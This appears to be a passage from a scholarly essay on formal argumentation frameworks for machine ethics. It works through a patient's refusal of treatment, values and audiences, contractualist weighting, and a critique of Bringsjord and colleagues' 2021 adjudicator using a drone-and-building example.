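*Refusal* and *Need* attack each other. The possible sets are the empty set, *Refusal* alone, *Need* alone, and both together. The set containing both is not conflict-free. *Refusal* alone and *Need* alone are each admissible, because each argument attacks its only attacker. The framework therefore has two preferred extensions, with one argument in each. The grounded extension is empty, because its construction starts from unattacked arguments and there are none. Dung's example of this pattern is Richard Nixon, who was presumably a pacifist because he was a Quaker and presumably not one because he was a Republican.

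At noon, the temperature chart adds a third argument:

- *Fever*: a high fever has left the patient severely confused, so the refusal does not express an autonomous decision.

Nothing attacks *Fever*, so it enters the grounded extension first. *Fever* attacks *Refusal*, the only attacker of *Need*, so *Need* enters next. *Refusal* stays out because nothing defends it against *Fever*. The grounded extension is {*Fever*, *Need*}, which is also the only preferred extension, so the doctor should treat the patient.

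The verdict has changed from undecided to "treat", although the doctor has withdrawn no argument and accepted no contradiction. Keeping *Refusal* is useful because later information may defeat *Fever*. Suppose that at two o'clock a nurse discovers that the chart belongs to the patient in the next bed. This new argument attacks *Fever* and nothing attacks it, so *Refusal* and *Need* conflict as they did in the morning, and the verdict is undecided again. A doctor who had deleted the autonomy principle at noon would now have to remember to restore it.

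Larger debates can leave more positions open. A retrospective on Dung's paper, subtitled *25 years later*, describes a debate about two drugs. The guidelines recommend the first drug, but a recent trial favours the second, and experts disagree about whether the trial's evidence is sufficient. The debate has three preferred extensions. Two include the first drug, one with each view of the trial, and the third includes the second drug with the view that the evidence is sufficient. Appearing in more extensions is not evidence for the first drug, because the count depends only on the pattern of attacks.

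Dung's definitions are easy to apply because they leave out the content of the arguments. Someone still has to decide that *Fever* attacks *Refusal* but not the reverse, and the framework contains no information for checking that decision. Bringsjord and colleagues criticise such abstract arguments for having no internal structure.

### Inside the arguments

ASPIC+, which grew out of a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2007, gives arguments an internal structure and derives the attacks from it. Modgil and Prakken (2014), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, describe it as a framework for specifying systems rather than a system in its own right. The user supplies premises and two kinds of rule. The premises of a strict rule guarantee its conclusion, as in "giving the medicine is a way of treating". The premises of a defeasible rule only create a presumption.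 With ⇒ for defeasible rules and the earlier letters for refusal, need, treatment and competence, the doctor's rules are:

- d₁: R ⇒ ¬T (if the patient refuses, then presumably no treatment)
- d₂: N ⇒ T (if the patient needs the treatment, then presumably treatment)
- d₃: ¬C ⇒ ¬d₁ (if the patient is not competent, then presumably rule d₁ does not apply)

The third rule works because ASPIC+ lets each defeasible rule have a name in the formal language, so that an argument can deny that the rule applies. Arguments can attack each other in three ways:

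- **Undermining** denies a premise. If the sister says that the patient was talking in their sleep and refused nothing, she undermines *Refusal* by denying R.
- **Rebutting** supports the opposite of a conclusion that someone reached by a defeasible rule. *Refusal* and *Need* rebut each other.
- **Undercutting** denies that a defeasible rule applies. *Fever* undercuts *Refusal*, because its conclusion is ¬d₁.

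Nobody can rebut or undercut a strict step, so someone who accepts that the doctor gave the medicine has to accept that the doctor treated the patient. The conclusion of *Refusal* is that the doctor should not treat the patient. This has no bearing on whether the patient is competent, so *Refusal* does not attack *Fever*.

Someone encoding the argument could avoid undercuts by adding competence to the first rule as an extra premise, as in the earlier repair (R ∧ C) → O¬T. Modgil and Prakken consider this option but prefer separate rules, partly because people jump to conclusions and withdraw them later. Separate rules also partly answer Dancy's complaint that the repaired principle confuses a reason with a condition for something to be a reason, because in the ASPIC+ version the refusal is the reason not to treat, and competence appears only in a rule about when refusals count.

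An undermining or rebutting attack fails if its target is strictly stronger than the attacking argument, according to an ordering the user supplies, but an undercut succeeds whatever the ordering. This seems right for the feverish patient. Even someone who puts autonomy above everything else has no reason to obey this refusal. Making *Refusal* stronger would not help, because the question is whether it applies.

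The morning verdict therefore depends on how autonomy ranks against wellbeing, while the noon verdict does not. If *Refusal* is stronger, its attack on *Need* succeeds and *Need*'s attack on it fails, so the doctor should not treat. If *Need* is stronger, the doctor should treat. If neither is stronger, both attacks succeed and the standoff remains. For the clear-headed patient, new information ends the standoff only if it undercuts one of the arguments.

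The noon verdict needs no ranking, but it depends on a moral claim, rule d₃, which someone who thinks that every refusal is binding would reject. Even people who accept the rule may disagree about how confused a patient has to be for it to apply. The rule is still much less controversial than a ranking of autonomy and wellbeing.

Ranking the rules may not be enough to determine which argument is stronger, because an argument can use several rules. Modgil and Prakken imagine a professor who snores in a university library. The rules say that people who snore are misbehaving, that people who misbehave may be denied access, and that professors may not be denied access. Suppose the rule about misbehaviour outranks the rule about professors, and the rule classing snoring as misbehaviour is the weakest of the three. Suppose also that it is less certain that the person snores than that the person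 is a professor. If the program compares the last rule in each argument, the professor has to leave, but if it compares the weakest elements of each argument, the professor can stay.

Modgil and Prakken report that many people favour comparing arguments by their last rules when reasoning about legal and other norms, and that comparing them by their weakest elements suits factual reasoning, where doubt about an early step should carry through to the conclusion. Medical arguments combine norms and facts. *Need* depends on both a prognosis and a duty, and it isn't obvious whether doubt about the prognosis should weaken the argument or whether only the importance of the duty should count.

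### Two audiences

One way to order conflicting arguments is by the values they serve. *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) builds on the work of the legal philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that people disagree about decisions "not because they commit some error of logic or calculation" but because they differ about rules, ends, values and how to interpret the facts. This view is nearly the opposite of Leibniz's hope that calculation could settle disputes. In a dispute about taxes, for example, both sides may agree that higher taxes promote equality, that lower taxes promote enterprise, and that equality and enterprise are both good. They still disagree if one side cares more about equality.

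Bench-Capon labels each argument with the value it promotes. An audience is a ranking of the values, and an attack succeeds for an audience unless that audience prefers the value of the target to the value of the attacker. Once the program has removed the attacks that fail, it can calculate extensions as before. *Refusal* promotes autonomy and *Need* promotes wellbeing, so there are two possible audiences:

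| | Morning | Noon |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy first | Do not treat | Treat |
| Wellbeing first | Treat | Treat |

In the morning, an audience that puts autonomy first ignores the attack on *Refusal*, so *Refusal* defeats *Need*. For the other audience, *Need* defeats *Refusal*. *Fever* promotes no value, so Bench-Capon would label it "fact". Every audience must rank fact above all the values, because preferring a value to a fact would be wishful thinking. At noon, *Fever* therefore defeats *Refusal* for both audiences, and both accept *Need*.

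Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, and subjectively acceptable if only some do. "Objectively" is a strong word for this, since it means only that no ranking of the listed values would change the result. The result also depends on which value each argument is labelled with. *Fever* combines a fact about the patient's temperature with a moral claim about which refusals count. If whoever encodes the arguments decided that *Fever* was about protecting patients and labelled it "wellbeing", an audience that put autonomy first would ignore it and leave the delirious patient untreated.

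Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation* offers a more systematic way to attach values to arguments. It uses a template: in these circumstances, we should perform this action, to bring about new circumstances that achieve a certain goal and promote a certain value. The template comes with seventeen critical questions, each of which suggests a way to attack the argument. One is whether achieving the goal promotes the stated value. Leaving the feverish patient untreated, for example, would not promote autonomy. An encoder who works through the questions is therefore less likely to mistake *Fever* for an argument about wellbeing.

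Different audiences can agree on a conclusion for different reasons. In Bench-Capon's main example, which comes from legal theory, a diabetic called Hal loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, who is out, and uses some of hers. The arguments are:

- A (life): Hal was justified, because people may use the property of others to save their own lives.
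- B (property): it is wrong to infringe other people's property rights. This attacks A.
- C (property): if Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights. This attacks B.
- D (life): nobody should die for being poor, so Hal could have taken the insulin even if he could not pay, and he therefore has no duty to pay. This attacks C.

In a framework without values, D defeats C, so B defeats A. D, which was meant to excuse Hal from paying, therefore makes it wrong for him to take the insulin. Ranking the values removes this odd result. If life ranks first, D defeats C and B survives, but B's attack on A fails. If property ranks first, D's attack on C fails, C defeats B, and A survives. Audiences with either ranking agree that Hal was justified and disagree only about compensation.

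The agreement disappears if someone objects that Hal endangered Carla's life. This argument, F, promotes life and attacks A. C attacks F because Carla is in no danger if Hal compensates her properly. If life ranks first, C's attack fails and F defeats A. If property ranks first, C defeats F and A survives. Paradoxically, only people who value property more than life then accept that Hal may take property to save his life. If Hal checked that Carla had plenty of insulin, that fact defeats F for both audiences, and A is objectively acceptable again. If nobody knows how much insulin Carla had, two factual arguments attack each other, and no ranking of life and property can settle the matter.

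Ranking values doesn't help either when both sides of a conflict appeal to the same value. In *Sophie's Choice*, the argument for saving one child and the argument for saving the other both promote life, so each defeats the other for every audience. Bench-Capon proves that an audience has exactly one preferred extension, and that it is non-empty, if no cycle of attacks involves only a single value. He considers such a cycle a sure sign of flawed reasoning, and thinks people should resolve such dilemmas before they put forward practical arguments. That seems too harsh on Sophie, because her dilemma comes from her situation and not from a flaw in her reasoning.

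The number of rankings also grows quickly, from two with two values to more than three and a half million with ten. In the worst case, a program may have to check them all to confirm that an argument is objectively acceptable. Bench-Capon expects most disputes to involve only a few values.

### Putting a price on an attack

An audience that ranks autonomy above wellbeing does so regardless of how much of each is at stake. It would respect a patient's mild reluctance to take a pill even if the patient would die without it. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* describes a system that takes these amounts into account. Its designers attach numbers to the facts of the case instead of ranking the principles in advance.

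In the example of a patient who refuses medicine from a care robot, the system may accept or reject the assumptions "respect autonomy" and "act beneficently", but the rules are fixed. Under one rule, giving the medicine to a patient who refuses it is contrary to respecting autonomy, and under another, withholding it from a patient at risk is contrary to acting beneficently. Without numbers, there are two stable positions, each keeping one principle and rejecting the other.

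The designers then give the refusal a weight of 9 and the risk of physical harm a weight of 7. An attack weighs as much as the weakest fact behind it. The attacks on autonomy and beneficence both depend on the refusal and the risk, so each weighs 7. The user can set an inconsistency budget, the weight of the heaviest attack the program may ignore. A budget of 7 or more allows a third position that keeps both principles. This position supports both giving and withholding the medicine, so the robot can't act on it, but it shows the user how serious the conflict is. To decide what to advise, the designers compare the weights behind the two actions. Withholding has 9 and giving has 7, so the system slightly favours respecting the refusal, and a human operator can override it.

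The designers say they assign no weights to the principles, but comparing 9 with 7 relies on a moral judgement, because it treats one point of reluctance as exactly as important as one point of risk. Someone who thought risk to life should count double would compare 9 with 14 and give the medicine. There is no neutral scale for both quantities, so the choice of units implicitly gives one principle priority over the other.

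The patient in this example also has severely reduced mental capacity, rated 8 on a scale of 10. In the design, this raises the estimated risk of harm but does not weaken the refusal. By the reasoning in *Fever*, such a patient's refusal might not count at all. A rule that undercut the refusal would reverse the advice without changing the weights, which is a good reason to look for undercuts before comparing numbers.

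### One person's objection against another's

The methods so far compare values or facts without regard to whose interests are at stake. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) starts from the people whom an action affects. It follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who held that an action is permissible if one can justify it by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. An objection to a principle has to come from an individual, concern that individual's own interests, and be one that anybody in the same position could raise. Objections from different people are not added together.

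Their worked example takes place at home. A person, whom they call α, has secretly smoked a cigarette. A household robot knows this and is now talking to β, who may be α's partner. Should the robot tell β? Each person's concern for each value has a weight:

| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The program first removes concerns too weak to matter. The threshold is 2, so it removes β's concern for privacy. This filter adapts an idea from *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+* by Wallner, Wyner and Zurek. The program then builds arguments from ASPIC+ rules. α has an argument against telling because the information is about α, α considers it sensitive, and someone else would receive it. β has an autonomy argument for telling because β would receive the information and could make better-informed choices with it. α's concern for autonomy passes the threshold but produces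 no argument, because telling β would not stop α from smoking.

The two arguments rebut each other. α's argument has a weight of 3 and β's has a weight of 2, so α's wins and the robot keeps the secret. Under a further rule, α's consent to the disclosure would undercut the privacy argument, and the robot could tell β without comparing weights.

Now suppose that three more relatives would like to know about the cigarette, each with a weight of 2. Their concerns and β's add up to 8, but the robot still keeps the secret because no single objection is stronger than α's. To illustrate the appeal of comparing objections directly, Marcos-Vidal and colleagues describe a car that must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and get scratched. The pedestrian's objection is far stronger than the owner's. Wallner and colleagues evaluate the arguments from each person's point of view and accept only what everybody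 accepts, which might leave the car with no verdict.

The ban on adding up objections is attractive when many scratched cars are weighed against one life. It is much less attractive when the objections are nearly equal, since a single objection of weight 3 defeats a million of weight 2. Ties are also awkward. If a lifeboat can reach either one swimmer or five, and all six have equally strong objections to being left to drown, the arguments on each side defeat those on the other. The grounded extension then supports neither course, although most people would save the five.

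The clear-headed patient raises a different problem. Autonomy and wellbeing are both the patient's own interests here, so the framework would have to compare two objections from one person, whereas Scanlon's theory is about what people can justify to each other. The sister can't object on the patient's behalf, because the framework is designed so that harm to one person doesn't give anyone else a legitimate objection. She could cite her own grief, but her actual view is that saving a life comes first, regardless of who is grieving.

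Scanlon's objections are meant to be independent of anyone's peculiar preferences, but the weight of 3 reflects α's own preferences. A more secretive smoker would have a stronger claim to secrecy, and β could win by reporting a 4. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people could manipulate the result in this way, and that they have only an informal account of how weights relate to reasonable rejection. They expect that in practice system designers would usually assign the weights or infer them from context.

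### Where the ranking comes from

All these methods need an ordering, a set of weights or a common scale to settle the conflict over the clear-headed patient, but none of them produces one. ASPIC+ accepts whatever ordering the user enters. Bench-Capon's method can calculate what follows for an audience that puts autonomy first, but not whether autonomy should come first. With only two arguments, whoever enters the ranking in effect chooses the verdict. The machine is applying somebody else's moral choice, so it seems misleading to say that it has resolved the conflict.

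A program that weighs conflicting moral arguments needs a ranking of values such as autonomy and wellbeing, and the ranking is often exactly what the two sides disagree about. One could answer that all reasoning starts from premises it does not prove, as Couturat noted about Leibniz, and that a program that weighs conflicting sensor readings also needs information about which sensor is more reliable. But engineers can test a sensor against the thing it measures, and there is no similar test for a ranking of values.

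A program could infer a ranking from people's behaviour instead of asking a designer for it. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) describes earlier work that estimates individuals' values from their survey choices and the motivations they give. In law, Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe systems that derive preferences among values from past decisions and apply them to new cases. But precedents can be ambiguous. In an English case of 1707, Keeble lured ducks to a pond he rented and shot them for sale, and a neighbour maliciously scared them away with gunfire. Keeble won. The court may have wanted to protect useful economic activity, or it may have cared about Keeble's rights on his own land, and these readings support different rankings. Even an unambiguous record would only show what courts have preferred, which varies by place and period.

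A more ambitious approach is to let the program reason about the ranking too. Modgil, in *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks* (2009), points out that preferences are often uncertain and disputed. He extends Dung's theory with arguments for ranking one argument above another, which attack the attacks between arguments rather than the arguments themselves. Modgil and Prakken, in *Reasoning about Preferences in Structured Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, bring the same idea to ASPIC+. Suppose the physician argues that autonomy matters more here because the patient has to live with the consequences. This disables *Need*'s attack on *Refusal* but leaves *Need* itself alone. The sister replies that wellbeing matters more because a dead patient has no autonomy left to respect. Her reply disables *Refusal*'s attack on *Need*.

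The physician's and the sister's arguments about the ranking now attack each other, so the same kind of conflict recurs one level up. A third argument could rank these two, but someone can dispute that as well, and if the dispute continues, the program will again need a preference from outside. The extra level can still help if someone's reason for a ranking is open to ordinary criticism. If the physician prefers autonomy only because of a hospital policy, and the policy turns out not to cover emergencies, this undercuts the physician's reason without any further ranking.

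The best defence of these methods is that stating the choice openly is useful, even if the machine doesn't make it. The physician and the sister may have argued for an hour about prognosis, side effects and what the patient said last year. If a program shows that the verdict depends only on how they rank autonomy and wellbeing, they can stop arguing about the rest. The program may also show, as it did at noon, that their disagreement makes no difference to the decision. Once someone has written down a ranking, they can also compare it with their own verdicts in other cases and with other people's verdicts.

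How to use an explicit ranking depends on whether the purpose of the conversation is persuasion or deliberation, a distinction drawn by Atkinson and Bench-Capon. To persuade the sister, the physician has to find arguments that succeed on her ranking or persuade her to change it. In deliberation, neither can impose a ranking, so they need to find one that both can accept. A program can list the arguments that would succeed with the sister. If there are none, it can identify which preference she would have to reverse, but she is under no logical pressure to do so. The same holds for the Jiminy advisor, which uses structured arguments to advise on dilemmas among stakeholders with different moral views.

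Stating the ranking also has a drawback, because many people have no fixed ranking. A doctor might respect a clear-headed adult's refusal of chemotherapy but overrule a refusal to wash hands before visiting a ward full of newborns. If a program requires this doctor to rank autonomy and wellbeing in a fixed order, either order will contradict one of the two judgements. The doctor could add more values, such as the safety of others, or make the ranking depend on the circumstances. With enough such additions, the ranking would match every verdict the doctor has already given, but it would offer little guidance on the next patient.

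## Adjudicating conflicting reports as they arrive

However the doctor ranks autonomy and wellbeing, the verdict also depends on reports about the patient. One nurse says the patient is lucid, another reports delirium, and the temperature chart may belong to the patient in the next bed. The doctor has to decide what to believe, perhaps before all the reports arrive. Bringsjord and colleagues designed their 2021 system for situations like this. Its central program, the adjudicator, takes an ethical principle as given, receives reports about whether the principle's conditions hold, and revises its recommendation as more reports arrive.

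### Seven requirements

Bringsjord and colleagues want a reasoner that can do seven things:

1. Withdraw conclusions when new information defeats them.
2. Resolve inconsistencies where appropriate, and otherwise keep reasoning in spite of them.
3. Use probabilities or degrees of belief as well as "true", "false" and "unknown".
4. Build arguments out of individual steps, so that people can inspect the reasons for a conclusion.
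5. Take every step, deductive or not, by an explicit rule that a program can check.
6. Reason about what people and machines know, believe, want, perceive, communicate and feel.
7. Tackle kinds of problem that no program can solve in every case.

The last requirement is less extravagant than it sounds, since every first-order prover already works on a problem of this kind.

The sixth is harder to meet. In first-order logic, two names for the same thing are interchangeable. Suppose a nurse believes that the patient in bed four is lucid, but doesn't know that this patient is the mayor. Swapping the names gives "the nurse believes that the mayor is lucid", which may well be false. A prover that treats belief as an ordinary relation will make such swaps and can derive contradictions.

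The closest earlier system is OSCAR, by the philosopher John Pollock. A user gives OSCAR some premises, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and a formula to establish. An argument that relies only on stronger statements can defeat a weaker one. Pollock rejected standard probability theory, so a strength of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance. His *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification* allows a human operator to set the strengths of the premises after considering their sources.

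Bringsjord and colleagues admire OSCAR but think it fails requirements 4, 5 and 6. It has formal rules for deductive steps but none for inductive ones, so nobody can check its inductive arguments step by step, and it is limited to first-order logic. Dung's abstract argumentation fails requirement 4 because its arguments have no internal steps, and Bench-Capon's value-based version has the same problem. They also reject ASPIC+ because its defeasible rules create only a presumption, although a program can easily check whether an argument follows those rules.

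### Who believes what, and when

The adjudicator reasons in a cognitive calculus, a formal language with operators for mental states and rules for using them. The 2021 paper uses a deliberately small one. B(a, t, φ) means that agent a believes φ at time t, and C(t, φ) means that φ is common knowledge at t. (C does not stand for competence here.) Beliefs can be about other beliefs. If L means "the patient is lucid", then B(doctor, noon, B(nurse, nine, L)) means that the doctor believes at noon that the nurse believed at nine that the patient was lucid.

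Standard deontic logic explains O by means of possible worlds. Bringsjord and colleagues reject possible worlds and hold that the rules of inference give B its whole meaning. The main rule is this:

If an agent believed φ₁, …, φₘ at earlier times, and these statements together prove φ, then the agent believes φ now.

The rule for common knowledge lets a program infer that everyone believes φ, that everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on.

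ShadowProver, the group's theorem prover, alternates between applying such rules and calling an ordinary first-order prover. Before each call, it replaces each belief formula with a single letter. The first-order prover therefore cannot substitute "the mayor" for "the patient in bed four" in "the nurse believes that the patient in bed four is lucid."

Taken literally, the main belief rule implies that an agent who has once believed something believes it for ever, because every statement proves itself. It also implies that an agent with contradictory beliefs soon believes everything, because everything follows from a contradiction. These idealised agents never change their minds, so the rule cannot satisfy requirement 1. In the 2021 system, changes of mind come from a separate calculation of how strongly the adjudicator believes something.

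That calculation goes back to Roderick Chisholm, who also devised the puzzle about the broken promise. Chisholm graded beliefs by asking whether it is more reasonable to believe a statement, believe its opposite or withhold judgement. *Strength Factors* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) turned these grades into a formal scale with five levels, partly because most people find raw probabilities hard to understand. Its system decides which of two statements is more reasonable by comparing their probabilities, if it has them. Otherwise it compares how easily it can prove each statement, or how much it would have to change its background knowledge to prove it. For example, accepting that it rained last week, even if it didn't, would take a smaller change than accepting that the moon is made of cheese.

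The 2021 paper compares numbers of agents instead. Other things being equal, the adjudicator finds one statement more reasonable than another if it thinks that more agents believe it. The paper defines four levels of belief in φ:

- **Level 1:** at least one other agent believes φ.
- **Level 2:** believing φ is more reasonable than withholding judgement.
- **Level 3:** believing φ is more reasonable than believing ¬φ.
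- **Level 4:** every agent believes φ.

Level 2 also requires level 1, and level 3 also requires level 2.

Finally, the designer splits the ethical principle into clauses, so that the principle holds exactly when all of them do. For example, the amended autonomy principle forbids treatment if the patient refuses and is competent, and a nurse might report only on competence. Agents can report that a clause holds, that it fails, or both, since some agents may be faulty sensors. The adjudicator has to work out from these reports whether the whole principle holds.

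### The doctrine of double effect as a program

The principle in the 2021 scenario is the doctrine of double effect, which Nallur and colleagues trace to Thomas Aquinas. It applies to actions that have both good and bad effects, and permits them on five conditions:

1. The action is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its net benefit is greater than some positive amount, γ.
3. The agent intends only the good effects.
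4. The agent does not intend any of the bad effects.
5. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), had already written these conditions as formulas. The formal version of condition 3 requires the agent to intend at least one good effect, which distinguishes it from condition 4, even though the two seem to repeat each other.

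Condition 5 was the hardest to write, because a program needs a test for when one effect is a means to another. The test is to delete every statement that mentions anything involved in the bad effect. If the good effect no longer follows, the bad effect was a means to it; otherwise, the bad effect was only a side effect.

They tried the test on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one version, someone can switch it to another track, where it would kill a third person. After the program deletes every statement about the third person, it still follows that switching the trolley saves the two. The death is therefore a side effect, and the doctrine permits the switch. In the other version, someone can stop the trolley by pushing the third person in front of it. Without that person nothing stops the trolley, so the death is a means and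 the doctrine forbids the push. Many people in an earlier experiment by Hauser and others gave the same two answers.

The test works less well when one person experiences both effects, as patients usually do. Suppose the medicine nauseates the feverish patient for an hour and then saves her life. Deleting every statement about the patient also deletes the grounds for saying that she survives. The test therefore counts the nausea as a means to her survival, and condition 5 forbids the treatment. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the definition is imperfect and less intuitive when the two effects share an object, and they call it a first attempt.

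They also proposed the condition that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all. They did not formalise it because it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different. The 2021 list omits this condition.

### Four reports about one building

A NATO squad has intelligence that attackers are using an old hospital to prepare an attack on civilians, but civilians may also be inside. The squad wants to know whether it may destroy the building. Bringsjord and colleagues treat every clause except clause 2 as settled. Blowing up a structure is not generally forbidden in itself, the agent's intentions are its own, and background knowledge determines what is a means to what. The squad therefore needs the reports only to determine whether the net benefit is large enough.

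The utility of destroying the building is γ if there are attackers and no civilians inside, 0 if there are no attackers, and negative if there are civilians. Clause 2 requires more than γ, but the best possible outcome is worth exactly γ, so the clause as written fails whatever the devices report. Requiring "at least γ" would fix this small slip.

The reports come from a high-altitude drone, a low-altitude drone and a soldier's wall-penetrating radar. After the radar's report, the squad patches a bug in the low-altitude drone and sends it back. The last column shows how strongly the adjudicator believes that clause 2 fails, according to Bringsjord and colleagues.

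| Time | Report | Clause 2 | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | High drone: nobody is inside | fails | 3 |
| t₂ | Low drone: a person in a doorway is both inside and not inside | no judgement | 2 |
| t₃ | Radar: two people seem to be assembling a weapon | holds | 1 |
| t₄ | Patched low drone: the men are civilians and the "weapon" is a car engine | fails | 3 |

At t₄ the adjudicator believes at level 3 that clause 2 fails. The doctrine therefore does not permit the squad to destroy the building.

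The second report is a good test of requirement 2 because the faulty drone believes a contradiction. By the belief rule, the drone should then believe both that clause 2 holds and that it fails. The adjudicator instead concludes from "background information" that the drone withholds judgement. That is a sensible way to treat a broken sensor, but the paper does not give the rule that justifies it.

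ShadowProver took 3.52 seconds to process the high drone's report, 3.82 for the faulty drone's, 2.88 for the radar's and 2.87 for the patched drone's. In that time it derived what each device believed about clause 2. For example, a drone that believes the building is empty must also believe that the clause fails.

### Recomputing the levels

Readers can check the strengths by hand, because they depend only on how many devices take each view. At t₂, one drone believes that clause 2 fails and the other withholds judgement. The counts are equal, so believing is not more reasonable than withholding. The belief should therefore be at level 1 under the printed definitions, but the paper's table lists it at level 2.

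Ties might count in favour of the belief, since the paper also describes the comparison as "at least as reasonable". The strength is then 3 at all four times, which differs from the paper's values at t₂ and t₃. The formal definition gives the same result because it requires only that for every agent with one attitude there is an agent with the other, so a single believer can match any number of doubters.

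The older paper contains the likely explanation. In *Strength Factors*, level 2 means that believing a statement is more reasonable than believing its opposite, and level 3 means that believing it is more reasonable than withholding judgement. The 2021 paper has these the other way round. With the 2017 order and no credit for ties, the results match the published ones exactly:

| | t₁ | t₂ | t₃ | t₄ |
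|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices that say clause 2 fails | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Devices that withhold judgement | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Devices that say clause 2 holds | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Published strength** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2021 definitions, ties don't count | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2021 definitions, ties count | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2017 order, ties don't count | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Bringsjord and colleagues probably swapped levels 2 and 3 by accident in the later paper. The swap does not affect the final recommendation, but a programmer who followed the printed definitions would get different strengths in the intermediate steps.

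"Every agent" in level 4 is also ambiguous. These calculations assume that it includes devices that have not reported yet. If it includes only devices that have reported, the adjudicator reaches the highest level at t₁, based on a single report from a drone that saw nobody.

### What the count leaves out

Even without that problem, the belief is as strong after one unopposed report as after all four. The 2017 paper's name for level 3, "beyond reasonable doubt", overstates the evidence at t₁.

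The result at t₄ is more troubling. The high drone and the patched drone both report that clause 2 fails, but for incompatible reasons. The high drone reports that the building is empty, and the patched drone reports that it contains civilians. By then two devices have detected people inside, so the high drone is almost certainly wrong. Its report still counts and creates the two-to-one majority. Without it, the count would be one to one, and the strength would fall to level 1 in the 2017 order.

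Majority voting on each detail would not help. Two of the three devices report that somebody is inside, two report that no attackers are inside, and two report that no civilians are inside. An adjudicator that followed these majorities would conclude that somebody is inside who is neither an attacker nor a civilian.

A person would probably reach the right answer differently, by noticing that the patched drone's report explains the radar's mistake. An object that looks like a weapon on radar may turn out to be a car engine when seen through a window. This explanation defeats the radar's argument no matter how many other devices agree with the radar. Formal argumentation can represent such an attack, but the four levels cannot, because they depend only on who believes what.

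Bringsjord and colleagues describe their system differently. Replying to an objection based on Arrow's theorem, a result about combining preferences, they say that the adjudicator weighs the arguments behind the reports and may disregard an assertion if a competing one has a stronger argument. They say this happens in the scenario, but it is hard to see where, since the definitions contain no measure of the strength of a device's argument. The calculation of strength seems to fail their own requirement 4, for much the same reason that abstract argumentation does.

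Counting also ignores reliability. A second high-altitude drone with the same blind spot would add another vote but almost no evidence. The older system could use probabilities, and OSCAR lets its user give a doubtful source less weight. The phrase "everything else being equal" in the 2021 paper allows for such adjustments, but the definitions include none.

The paper also gives no minimum strength of belief for acting. At t₃ one device reports that clause 2 fails and another reports that it holds, so the adjudicator believes both at level 1. If the squad had to decide then, it would need a rule about which mistake is worse. Destroying a building full of civilians is irreversible, while waiting might allow an attack to go ahead. The scenario avoids this choice because the patched drone reports in time.

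### A dispute about facts

The devices' reports conflict about who is in the building and what they are doing there, but not about the doctrine of double effect, the value of γ or the utilities, which the designers supplied. The system therefore adjudicates evidence under one agreed principle. In the patient's case, it could help a doctor whose nurses disagree about delirium, but not the physician and the sister, who agree that the patient is clear-headed.

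The scenario could easily have included a moral dispute. Bringsjord and colleagues list loss of life among the possible bad effects, and destroying the building would prevent the attack by killing the attackers. Someone could object that those deaths are a means to the good effect, so clause 5 fails. A defender of the strike might answer that only civilian deaths count as bad, which a pacifist would deny. More drone reports would not settle that argument, and neither would counting the pacifist's and the defender's opinions as if they were sensor reports.

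Confucian ethics rejects the doctrine as a whole, as Bringsjord and Govindarajulu mention in the joint paper by Nallur and colleagues. They are exploring whether their approach, which lets a designer choose any ethical theory that someone has formalised, can accommodate Confucian ethics. An adjudicator that used a Confucian principle might give a different verdict on the same reports, and the 2021 system has no way to choose between the two verdicts. Nallur would prefer a machine that can switch between principles and techniques, partly because replacing a technique is expensive once people have built their infrastructure around it.

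The system can still be useful despite this limitation. Many moral disputes depend on facts, and a hospital could reasonably want a program that tracks who reported what and when.

### Perception, knowledge and later work

Bringsjord and colleagues' plan for ethical machines has four steps: choose an ethical theory, automate proofs about what it requires, build that reasoning into a robot's operating system, and install the system in a physical robot. For this scenario, they completed the first step and programmed part of the reasoning for the second. They describe the third step as incomplete and the fourth as partly finished.

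They also discuss the objection that their reasoning starts only after the difficult work of perception is done, since something has to turn a camera's image into the formula "a person is inside". They reply that this is outside their expertise, admit that they took liberties in the scenario, and hope to combine their work with others' research on perception. This division of labour is fair in many cases but less so here, because three of the four reports are wrong or defective, and the mistakes arise in detecting and interpreting what is there.

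Another objection is that people have to write the system's knowledge by hand. Bringsjord and colleagues plan to connect it to existing databases of general knowledge. They also suggest that an agent might produce new knowledge by drawing conclusions from what it perceives and then reasoning from those conclusions. But deduction from a false premise can lead to more false conclusions. The radar's report relies on the assumption that people who seem to be assembling a weapon are planning an attack and so are not civilians. An agent that reasoned further from this conclusion would acquire more false beliefs until somebody looked through the window and discovered the mistake.

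Speed could matter too. In *Adjudication of Arguments in Autonomous-Driving AI*, Giancola, Bringsjord and colleagues (2020) discuss a self-driving car that hit and killed a pedestrian, a death they believe logical reasoning over the sensors' reports could have prevented. The car's radar detected the pedestrian about 5.6 seconds before the collision, and its laser scanner did so less than half a second later. At the fastest speeds recorded in the building scenario, processing two reports one after the other takes 5.75 seconds. Better hardware or simpler formulas might shorten this, but a car also needs time to brake.

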